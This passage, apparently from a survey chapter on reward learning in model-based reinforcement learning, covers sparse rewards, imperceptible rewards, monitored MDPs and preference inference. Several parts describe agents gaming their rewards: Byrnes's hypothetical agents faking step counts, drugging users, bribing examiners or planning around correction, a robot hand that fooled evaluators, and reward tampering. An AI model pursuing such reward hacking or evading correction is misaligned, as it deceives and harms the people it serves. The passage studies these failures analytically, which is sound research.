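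Such figures can be far off. On the linear control tasks, the formula with worst-case constants overestimated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a median factor of nearly 2,000. It came within about 5% of the best ratio on some nonlinear test problems when it used the measured effect of each error on the return instead. Measuring those effects requires evaluating the policy in slightly altered models, which may be impractical for large systems. Timor and colleagues also analyse noisy and biased labels, which matter more for agents that only sample their rewards.

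### Rewards that the model leaves out

Rewards in practical tasks are often sparse, meaning they are zero at almost every step. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that predicting such rewards can be what limits a model-based agent, even when the rewards are in the training data. The paper examined DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, which trains its policy entirely on predicted rewards.

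In a version of RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm has to push a block into a bin, push another block off the table and press a button, in that order. It receives small rewards for getting closer to completing each task and a reward of 300 for completing it. The reward model didn't reliably detect the end of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, a simulated wheel loader has to tip rocks into a truck. The reward model missed the rewards for successful dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks beside the truck.

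Lee and colleagues trace the problem to timing. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 50. A model that predicts it at step 51 is off by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2. A model that always predicts 0 is off by 1 only at step 50, for a total of 1. Training therefore favours predicting no reward unless the model can get the timing exactly right. The exact step is often impossible to predict because the camera may not show the moment when the block touches the bin.

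A model that minimises squared error could also spread its prediction of a reward over several steps. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to arrive at any of five steps, predicting 0.2 at each gives a total error of 0.8, compared with 1 for predicting no reward, and the predictions still add up to 1. However, when Lee and colleagues compared loss functions, their networks predicted rewards on a roughly logarithmic scale. On that scale, spreading a reward of 300 over five steps gives predictions of about 2 per step when converted back, or about 11 in total. This may help explain why large rewards almost vanished from the predictions.

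The remedy is to blur the rewards in time before training. Each reward is replaced by a weighted average of the rewards around it:

new r_t = Σ f_i r_(t+i), with Σ f_i = 1

Smoothing rewards with equal weights over nine steps takes one line of code and turns a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 1/9. A prediction that is one step late then has a squared error of 2/81, while one that leaves the reward out has an error of 9/81. Being one step late therefore produces less than a quarter of the error of omission, whereas without smoothing it produces twice as much.

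Blurring the rewards clearly improved DreamerV3's performance on RoboDesk, on Earthmoving and on a task in which a robot hand turns a block, with three runs per task. It made little difference on two standard benchmarks where the rewards were already easy to predict. Larger reward models barely helped on RoboDesk. Drawing half the training sequences from those with a sparse reward did help, but the agent learned more slowly than with blurring. Hafner and colleagues later used a similar remedy for Dreamer 4.

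Better predictions didn't always produce a better agent. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, blurring rewards across both earlier and later steps improved the prediction of 15 out of 19 kinds of reward, but the agent's score fell. Lee and colleagues suspect that false alarms were the cause, since a model trained on such rewards has to predict some of them before they have been earned. Spreading rewards only to later steps caused fewer false alarms and gave better scores. It also has the theoretical advantage that, with suitable discounting, it doesn't change which policy is best.

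Other researchers explain the trouble with sparse rewards differently. *HarmonyDream* (2023) attributes it to an imbalance in training. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so the error in predicting images can far outweigh the error in predicting a single reward. HarmonyDream corrects this by adjusting the weights of the two errors during training. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) attributes the problem to poor exploration and trains the dynamics model to favour outcomes with higher rewards. This considerably improved DreamerV3's performance on several tasks with sparse rewards.

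Exploration can't explain all of Lee and colleagues' results. In one test, they gave another model-based algorithm, MBPO, 100 recorded episodes from an agent that had mastered the robot-hand task, so MBPO's data included the rewards from the start. MBPO learned the first part of the task with blurred rewards but failed with the original ones.

### Events that the model never imagines

A reward can also be missing because the dynamics model never predicts the event that earns it. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, tested models that predict the frames of Atari games. They started each model from a real game situation, gave it the recorded actions and had it predict the next 60 steps. They then calculated the predicted return with a separate program they had trained to recognise rewards in a pair of frames. To find the source of the error in that return, they replaced a few of the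 predicted steps with real ones and measured how much of the error disappeared.

Most of the error came from the few steps around a reward or the end of an episode. Replacing these steps removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for the same number of random steps. The imagined frames at these steps looked no worse than the rest, and replacing the frames that had the largest pixel errors removed only 15%. The pattern also held with the models' own reward predictors, wherever those predictors were reliable on real frames.

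Liu and Tang then checked whether the missing rewards were merely early or late. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, their simplest model produced only 9% of the rewards at the right step. Allowing for errors of up to eight steps raised this to 15%. Most of the rewards were missing altogether, so correcting the timing would have recovered few of them. A wrong imagined reward therefore isn't always caused by the reward model. This doesn't contradict the RoboDesk results, which come from different tasks and a different kind of model.

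The researchers replaced the simple dynamics model with a more capable diffusion network, which turns noise into frames as Dreamer 4 does. The new model recovered many of the events.

| Game | Rewards found: simple model | Rewards found: diffusion | Return error: simple model | Return error: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9% | 94% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 35% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Breakout | 7% | 23% | 1.41 | 0.88 |
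| Seaquest | 6% | 36% | 1.35 | 0.57 |

The same network also outperformed the simple model when trained to make a single best prediction instead of sampling, so the gain seems to come from the network itself. The network still missed most of the rewards in Breakout and Seaquest.

These errors also affect decisions. When the models ranked eight plans, replacing the steps around rewards improved the ranking in all seven reliable comparisons, while replacing random steps made little difference.

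### Rewards for states that never occur

Designers can adapt the reward model to the dynamics model's errors instead of improving the dynamics model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point per shot, and gains 20 for a bullseye and 10 for any other hit. The shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit earned.

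The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to contain both the target and the bullet, the model draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. A reward model trained on real images hasn't learned to give this image 20 points, and more real data wouldn't help. Even a correct hand-written reward function gives it no points, because it checks for the real explosions.

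Talvitie's remedy is to run the dynamics model and the real game side by side, from the same starting point and with the same actions. At each step, the reward model receives the imagined state as its input and the real reward as its target. It can then learn that this particular malformed explosion is worth 20 points. For deterministic games, and for simulated runs whose actions don't depend on the current state, Talvitie proves that

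error in value ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) × average |R(s,a) − R̂(z,a)|

where s is the real state at step t, z is the imagined state at the same step, and R̂ is the reward model. Unlike the bound by Timor and colleagues, this one has no separate term for the dynamics. An imagined state can be wrong without doing any harm, as long as it receives the right reward.

In the version of Shooter with patches too small for accurate predictions, planning failed with the hand-written reward function and did poorly with a reward model trained on real states. With a reward model trained on imagined states, the agent performed nearly as well as a planner with a perfect model, provided that the dynamics model had also been trained on its own imagined states. When the patches were large enough, the choice of reward model mattered much less. Talvitie accepts that learning rewards is relatively straightforward if the agent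 can learn accurate dynamics.

To use this method, designers must be able to restart the real environment from chosen states, which is easy in a game but hard with a physical robot. They also have to retrain the reward model whenever the dynamics model changes, because the new dynamics model will have different errors.

The same risk exists in current robotics. *WoVR* (2026) describes a system that trains robot policies inside a learned video model, using a classifier to detect whether the robot has succeeded in each generated frame. The classifier is trained on labelled examples of success, but during policy training its outputs depend on frames that may contain the video model's errors.

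Talvitie's remedy can work only if the imagined state retains some evidence of what happened. In Shooter, a hit leaves a malformed explosion in the imagined frame, which the reward model can learn to recognise. If the dynamics model predicts the same frame for a hit and a miss, a reward model given only that frame cannot distinguish them, and the dynamics model has to improve.

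## Rewards that depend on facts the agent cannot observe

In Shooter, the real game at least shows whether a shot has hit, but in other tasks the real observations leave out the fact that determines the reward. Suppose a delivery robot can either ring the doorbell or leave the parcel quietly on the step. Ringing is worth 1 to most customers but −5 to one with a sleeping baby, and the robot can't see whether there is a baby. What it can learn depends on how often customers rate the delivery.

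If every customer leaves a rating, the robot sees the reward but not its cause. If a baby is asleep in a tenth of the houses, ratings for ringing average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and the robot can learn this average from its records as it would for any random reward. It can also learn about individual houses, because a −5 at one address on Monday is evidence that a baby will be there on Tuesday. This is an ordinary POMDP in which the reward is also an observation. The hidden cause makes learning harder, but the robot still gets a reward label from every delivery.

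If only some customers leave ratings, the robot collects data on movement much faster than data on rewards. If no customers leave ratings, it may have no way to learn whether ringing is good.

### A problem that no data can solve

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which the agent never sees the reward. The agent starts in a state worth 1/2 and chooses between two actions at every step. One action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It receives the same observation in every state, so it can't find out from experience, even though it can choose again after every mistake.

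In Kosoy's version, the agent knows the reward function but not the transitions. Renaming the states reverses this. If each state takes the name of the action that leads to it, the agent knows the transitions, and only the reward is uncertain:

| | Reward in the left state | Reward in the right state |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis L** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hypothesis R** | 0 | 1 |

Both versions describe the same problem, in which the agent doesn't know how its actions affect the reward. A designer can treat that relationship as part of either the reward function or the dynamics, so the example doesn't show that rewards are harder to learn than dynamics.

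Bayes' rule shows why data can't help. Only one observation is possible, so both hypotheses give every sequence of observations a probability of 1. If the agent starts with equal odds, its belief in hypothesis L after any number of steps is

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

Whatever the agent does, its expected reward at each step after the first is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An agent that knew the right hypothesis would get 1. The expected returns are

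- any policy: 1 / [2(1 − γ)]
- an informed agent: 1/2 + γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, these are 5 and 9.5. The gap between them is the agent's regret, the return it loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. In a learnable task, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent's horizon grows. Here the agent keeps losing half a unit per step.

Designers could replace the hidden reward with its expected value, which here is always 1/2. Kosoy points out that this leaves every policy's expected return unchanged but hides the regret. No agent can score more than 1/2 per step on the substitute reward, so the uninformed agent appears optimal.

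### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

This example is a problem because the two states differ in reward but in nothing that anyone could observe. Kosoy imagines Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity. She never sees the person in Africa whose life it saves, but people can measure that person's health. If Alice instead cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition made no difference to the world, no measurement could reveal that condition.

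Kosoy's remedy is to allow only measurable rewards. She defines an instrumental state by the probabilities of the observations that would follow each possible sequence of actions. If two situations have the same probabilities for every sequence, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The left and right states in the example are therefore the same instrumental state, so a reward function can't give them different rewards.

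The reward must also respect mixtures. If a state behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others, its reward has to be the average of theirs. Finally, it must be continuous, so that predictions about the very distant future have little influence on it. Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that ends with certainty and a way of scoring its record h such that

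R(state) = average of score(h)

where the state is the one that existed when the experiment began. A single score can be wrong, but the scores are right on average.

Suppose a sound part is worth 1 and a cracked part is worth 0. A tapping test gives a clear ring for 80% of sound parts and 30% of cracked ones. If the agent scores a clear ring as 1.4 and a dull one as −0.6, the average score is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for a sound part and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for a cracked one. The agent never sees the reward, but it can estimate the average reward to any desired accuracy by tapping enough parts of the same kind and averaging their scores.

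An experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy describes an imaginary AI that makes paperclips from scrap metal inside a closed box. It pulls levers to control the machinery and hears sounds that give it only partial information about what is happening. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The AI therefore has to open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work, and keep it closed the rest of the time.

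In another of Kosoy's examples, the state is fully visible but the reward isn't. A robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the colour and size of every ball and the position of every bin, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier until it experiments with a ball. The reward rule, "heavy balls in this bin", is fixed in advance. Because the missing fact is about how balls behave, the robot learns the reward by learning the dynamics.

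Kosoy proves that an agent can learn in problems like this one. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, pauses to run the reward experiment, and repeats. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, so the bound falls by a factor of 10 if the agent looks 1,000 times further ahead. The corresponding bound for visible rewards uses a square root, so it falls by a factor of about 32. The proof assumes that no mistake is permanent and that the experiment takes a limited time on average.

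The remedy excludes some goals that people might reasonably give a machine. Kosoy mentions a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives only a blank signal after its destruction, all the futures in which it is destroyed are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward whether or not the person survives. Designers can allow these rewards by giving up the guarantee that the agent can learn them. Kosoy also suggests an adviser who already knows which irreversible actions are worth taking, but leaves the proof to future work.

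### When the reward is visible only sometimes

In many practical tasks, the agent sees its reward only some of the time, for example because a supervisor goes home in the evening or a sensor covers only part of a building. In 2024, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues proposed a model of such tasks in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. It adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward.

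The monitor has its own states, actions and transition probabilities. The agent always sees the state of the environment and the state of the monitor, and at each step it acts on both. The environment then produces a reward r_env, and the monitor either passes it on unchanged or shows nothing. The monitor also produces a reward of its own, r_mon, which is often a cost for being watched. The agent should maximise

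Σ γᵗ (r_env + r_mon)

including every r_env that it doesn't see. When the supervisor leaves the room, the task stays the same and only the feedback stops. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts this with a POMDP, in which the hidden part is the state of the environment and not the reward.

Optimistic exploration, a standard method, fails when rewards are hidden. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is as good as possible, then lowers its estimate if the reward it sees is disappointing. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin, a large coin further away and a button. The agent sees the value of the coins only after it has pressed the button, and being monitored reduces its reward. Unless it presses the button, it keeps the same optimistic value for both coins, so it takes the nearer, smaller one every time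 and never discovers its mistake. Adding informative penalties on all the empty squares doesn't help, because they give the agent even more reason to finish quickly. The problem is therefore different from sparse rewards, which the agent always sees.

Partial visibility also changes which part of the task needs more data. If the monitor shows the reward 5% of the time, trying an action 2,000 times gives 2,000 examples of what happens next but only about 100 of the reward. The typical error in the average reward would be about 4.5 times as large as with all 2,000 examples.

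### An algorithm for hidden rewards

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, built a model-based algorithm for such tasks. They started from an existing method, MBIE-EB, which estimates the transitions and rewards from counts and then adds a bonus to the reward of each state-action pair:

estimated reward + β / √N

N is the number of times the agent has tried the pair, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.5 after four tries and 0.1 after a hundred. The agent plans with these inflated rewards, so it favours actions it knows little about.

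Kazemipour and colleagues made three changes, and the second and third each fix a problem left by the one before. The first change gives separate bonuses to the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions. The bonus for an environment reward depends on a count that goes up only when the agent sees that reward. If the reward is permanently hidden, the count stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent keeps going back to look for it forever.

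To prevent this, the algorithm replaces optimism with pessimism for any environment reward the agent has never seen, assuming that the reward has the lowest possible value, r_min. It keeps the bonuses for the monitor's rewards and for the transitions. The agent may then give up too early, avoiding places whose rewards it could have seen with more effort.

The last change therefore sets aside some episodes just for looking. In these "observe" episodes, the agent ignores the task and earns an artificial reward for reaching state-action pairs whose environment reward it hasn't yet seen. The size of this reward is an upper estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal the number. After n failed tries, the estimate is

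1 − e^(−c/n)

where c is a constant that sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent keeps trying for a while and then gradually loses interest. A smaller bonus for rarely tried pairs also encourages it to learn the routes.

In all other episodes, the agent pursues the task using the pessimistic estimates. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With natural logarithms, that would be about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes.

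Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. This limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. They also show that essentially no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ρ in a simpler problem without states.

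The limit is far too loose to predict training times. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion for the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments. The researchers tuned the algorithm by hand for each environment instead of using the settings from the proof.

### What the agent did in the tests

The main test was Bottleneck, a small grid where a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, gold bars give 0.1 and a snake gives −10. Some other squares also give −10, but the monitor never reveals their rewards. The agent sees the remaining rewards only while the monitor is on, which adds a reward of −0.2 per step, and it has to reach a button to switch the monitor on or off. The policy with the best worst-case return switches the monitor off if it starts on, and takes the shortest route to the chest that avoids the snake and the squares whose rewards are never revealed.

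The new algorithm learned this policy both when the active monitor always showed the reward and when it did so only 5% of the time, though it took much longer at 5%. In a comparison over 30 runs, Directed-E², the best earlier algorithm for such tasks, kept walking onto the squares with unrevealed rewards because it started with random guesses about them and never received any data to correct those guesses. With pessimistic initial guesses, Directed-E² should eventually find the right policy too, but in further tests it still learned more slowly than the new algorithm.

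The new algorithm did better than Directed-E² in 43 of 48 other combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well in the remaining five. Some monitors required the agent to ask whichever of several experts was present, and others showed rewards only after a correct sequence of actions. The agent could eventually see every reward in all 48 combinations, so these results concern efficient exploration, not permanently hidden rewards.

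Given a correct model of the monitor in advance, the algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps in the 5% version of Bottleneck. A model-free agent such as Directed-E² can't readily use that information. An agent that learns dynamics can plan a route to a place where rewards are visible, which is an advantage only when some rewards are hidden. So far, though, the algorithm relies on counting visits and works only in tasks small enough to list every state.

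### If the reward never appears

The algorithm never learns rewards that are permanently hidden and stays pessimistic about them. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three paths. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts the agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the chest.

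This caution was certain to help in Bottleneck because the researchers had made the hidden squares as bad as the snake. In other environments, it could make the agent miss out on a lot of reward. Suppose the rewards are the same as in Bottleneck, but a designer is 99% sure that the hidden path leads to the chest. Taking that path has an expected reward of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, compared with 0.1 for the gold. The algorithm still takes the gold because it considers only the worst case. To do better, it would need prior knowledge about the reward, which it can't get from its own experience.

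*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls the task "hopeless" if the agent can never see any reward. An agent that assumes the worst about every state has no reason to prefer one over another, so in a task that never ends it can only avoid the monitor's penalties. Pessimism doesn't solve Kosoy's example either. An agent that chooses left or right by tossing a coin guarantees an average reward of 1/2 per step under both hypotheses, and no policy can guarantee more.

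Rewards may also disappear after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) studies agents that pursue several kinds of reward and choose their actions partly by how much of each they have already collected. Without rewards at deployment, such an agent can't keep track of its totals. A reward model can supply estimates, but the paper gives an example in which the best policy with estimated rewards differs from the best policy with real ones. Suppose a courier robot needs 10 units of income before it turns to another goal, and a delivery pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. A reward model that predicts the average gives 5 every time, so after one delivery the robot can't tell whether it has reached its target.

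### Is the world full of rewards?

Permanently hidden rewards may be rare in practice. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that an agent with rich access to the world will have "no shortage of grounded signals" to base its reward on. They call a signal grounded if it measures the consequences of an action. Their examples include costs, exam results, energy consumption, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels.

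Silver and Sutton contrast grounded rewards with an expert's ratings of actions, made before anyone has seen the results. An agent trained on these ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. People can still provide grounded rewards by reporting what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton consider better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The delivery robot could likewise ask about the doorbell.

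Silver and Sutton's proposal addresses much of the concern about facts the agent cannot observe. A camera cannot detect pain or tiredness, but a person can report them, so some experiment reveals them in Kosoy's sense. The proposal also weakens the claim that rewards are harder to learn than dynamics. Suppose designers define a fitness assistant's reward as a fixed formula of heart rate, sleep and steps, all of which the assistant observes. If the assistant can predict those readings, it can calculate the reward. Silver and Sutton describe a world model that predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep might change after the assistant recommends a gym.

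No single signal can represent everything that users want, so Silver and Sutton suggest adapting the reward to each user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output the reward as one number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The agent would optimise this reward, while the system around it used the user's feedback to adjust which signals the network uses and how it combines them, with the aim of increasing the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, and it could allow a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of learning.

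Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably be built around reinforcement learning but thinks this plan for its rewards would fail. A signal can be easy to measure without measuring what the user wants. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Similarly, an agent could increase recorded sleep by drugging the user, or raise a Spanish exam mark by bribing the examiner. In each case the agent can observe its reward, but that reward differs from the intended one.

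Silver suggested in a podcast that feedback would correct such behaviour, because a system that noticed people's distress would act differently. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained to be done. Byrnes replies that feedback is one more signal the agent can influence, for example by forcing people to express satisfaction. He has a similar objection to bi-level optimisation. If the system can choose any weighting of 100 measured signals as its reward function, but every weighting rewards dangerous behaviour, then a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

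That conclusion depends on how capable the agent is. Byrnes accepts that designers can currently train an agent, notice what goes wrong, correct the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. His examples are thought experiments about such agents and don't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody yet has strong reason to trust any plan for one.

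The theory of monitored tasks excludes Byrnes's cases by assumption. Kazemipour and colleagues require a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing. A step tracker on a paint shaker violates this assumption because it reports thousands of steps that nobody took.

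## Rewards that have to be inferred from people

What a person wants doesn't come with a number, so an agent has to infer it from what the person does or says. Suppose the delivery robot's customers stop rating deliveries and instead choose in an app between "ring the bell" and "leave quietly". The robot sees every choice, but it can't directly observe the reward, which is a latent factor behind those choices.

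### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In the standard version, which Steinhardt and Evans describe in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the learner gets the states, the actions, the transition model and a record of what a person did in each state. Only the reward function is missing, and the learner estimates it with Bayes' rule:

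P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × product of P(a|s,R) over the recorded actions

The term P(a|s,R) is a model of the person. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Most learners therefore assume that people make mistakes, but that they make costly mistakes less often:

P(a|s,R) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a'))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action under the reward function R, and the sum runs over all available actions a'. The number β measures how rational the person is. Someone with β = 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very large β almost always chooses the best action. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality.

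This version assumes the dynamics are known. That is reasonable for someone parking a car, because a simulator can supply the transition model. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the assumption fails for YouTube videos and history books, where the transition model is unknown and the learner first has to work out what people did. Suppose a film shows a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. It isn't obvious whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but labeling the actions in the film requires assuming an answer.

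### Asking for comparisons

Designers can also ask people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The learner usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

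where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains how the learner fits a reward model to such choices. It adjusts the model to minimise the sum of −log P(chosen clip), much as an agent fits a transition model to recorded transitions.

Suppose the clips have true total rewards of 3 and 1, and β = 1. People then prefer the first clip with probability 0.88. A reward model that gives both clips the same total predicts 0.5, and its average loss is 0.69 per choice. A model with the correct gap of 2 has an average loss of 0.37.

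Comparisons can work well with little data. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 of them. The evaluator spent less than an hour on them, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Data on the reward were therefore far scarcer than data on the dynamics, with one comparison for every 4.7 minutes of experience. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Inferring a reward from people isn't always difficult, at least when they can recognise success by sight.

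### One behaviour, many rewards

The choice probability in the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of 2 with β = 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and so does a gap of 1 with β = 2. If β is the same for every choice, this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best.

It does matter if people choose more carefully in some situations than in others. Suppose a customer picks quiet delivery over ringing 88% of the time, and fast delivery over slow delivery 88% of the time. If she chooses carelessly about noise, with β = 1, and attentively about speed, with β = 2, the reward gaps are 2 for quiet and 1 for speed. The robot should then choose a slow, quiet delivery over a fast, noisy one. If the β values are swapped, it should choose the fast, noisy one.

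Even the sign of the gap is uncertain, because a gap of −2 with β = −1 also gives 0.88. Those values describe a customer who usually picks the option she likes less.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. They explain a person's policy π by pairing a reward function R with a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows the person's policy in every state, so more observation can't help.

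Their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. They also give three simple explanations that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
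| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything |

More generally, a perfect maximiser of R behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and the three in the table contain hardly anything else. A realistic explanation, with particular wishes and biases, is probably longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R either. These arguments are only partly formal, because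 the length of a program depends on the programming language.

People nevertheless regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how wishes lead to actions, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't establish them. Designers can also build such assumptions into a learner. For instance, requiring β to be positive rules out the customer who prefers what she rejects. Inference is therefore still possible under the theorem, but the learner needs more than behaviour to do it.

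### Why the dynamics are easier to check

If a robot predicts that a door will open and the door stays shut, either the robot's transition model was wrong or the outcome was unlikely, and more pushes will show which. Similarly, if a model of a customer predicts that she will choose "ring" and she keeps choosing "leave quietly", the model is wrong. But the error could be in the planner, the reward function, or both, and designers can repair the model by changing either one.

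Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour, yet an AI that acts on them may do very different things. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by a co-author of the Occam's razor paper, contrasts this with physics. If one theory is general relativity and another is that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment can distinguish them, but it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses because their predictions are the same. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. If she wants the coffee, an assistant should buy more. If she would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it, the assistant should help her to cut down.

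The contrast has an exception, because two dynamics models that predict the same observations are interchangeable only if the reward depends on things they both predict. Shaw and colleagues' two models of the "float" action predicted the same observations but gave different expected rewards once a hidden state carried a reward.

### Nothing to calibrate against

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent needs a likelihood, P(data | intended reward), to learn the intended reward from human data. This likelihood gives the probability of the data under each reward the person might intend. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to specify it.

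A sensor model is also a likelihood, but the technician could calibrate it by measuring the true distance with a tape and comparing it with the rangefinder's readings. To calibrate a model of customers' choices in the same way, the technician would need customers whose true wishes were already known.

Suppose the app lists "ring" above "leave quietly", and a customer presses "ring" eight times out of ten. Two designers interpret the same data:

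- The first assumes that customers press the option they prefer 80% of the time. The data are then (0.8/0.2)⁶ = 4,096 times as probable if she prefers ringing as if she prefers quiet.
- The second assumes that customers press the top button 80% of the time, whatever they want. The data are then equally probable either way, so they contain no information about her wishes.

If she does prefer ringing, both assumptions give the recorded presses the same probability. Swapping the buttons would distinguish between them, because the second designer expects her to switch to "leave quietly". If she keeps pressing "ring", though, she may like the bell, or she may believe that "ring" means a phone call. Asking her would probably settle it, but only if we assume she understands the question and answers truthfully.

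Boltzmann rationality is one likelihood that designers can specify. Everitt and colleagues warn that it doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to ignore a valid correction as uninformative.

One alternative avoids specifying the likelihood. The agent observes how the user updates the reward function and learns to predict this process like any other part of the world. It then predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximizes that function. Part of learning the reward thus becomes learning dynamics. This works only if the user's updates follow stable rules that the agent can learn, and the result is only as good as the reward function the user would have chosen.

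### What a wrong model of a person costs

Steinhardt and Evans show how mistaken assumptions about people lead a learner to infer the wrong reward. For example, someone might walk to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes she knew it was closed, it infers that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work has a cost of 1, and the learner has to estimate how much finishing is worth to her. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed rational choice with some random error was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally finished, this learner attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started.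 A second learner allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

Predictive accuracy doesn't protect against such errors. Suppose someone does a dull task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model that has her goal right but contains two small mistakes about her schedule is correct on only 98%, so a learner that selects for accuracy picks the wrong reward.

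### Evaluators who misjudge what happened

Comparisons can also mislead because people judge what they believe they saw. OpenAI's researchers used the judgements of people watching videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, where it appeared from the camera's angle to be gripping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

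That fix was possible because the researchers could see what had gone wrong. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, look for a more general one. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and assume that

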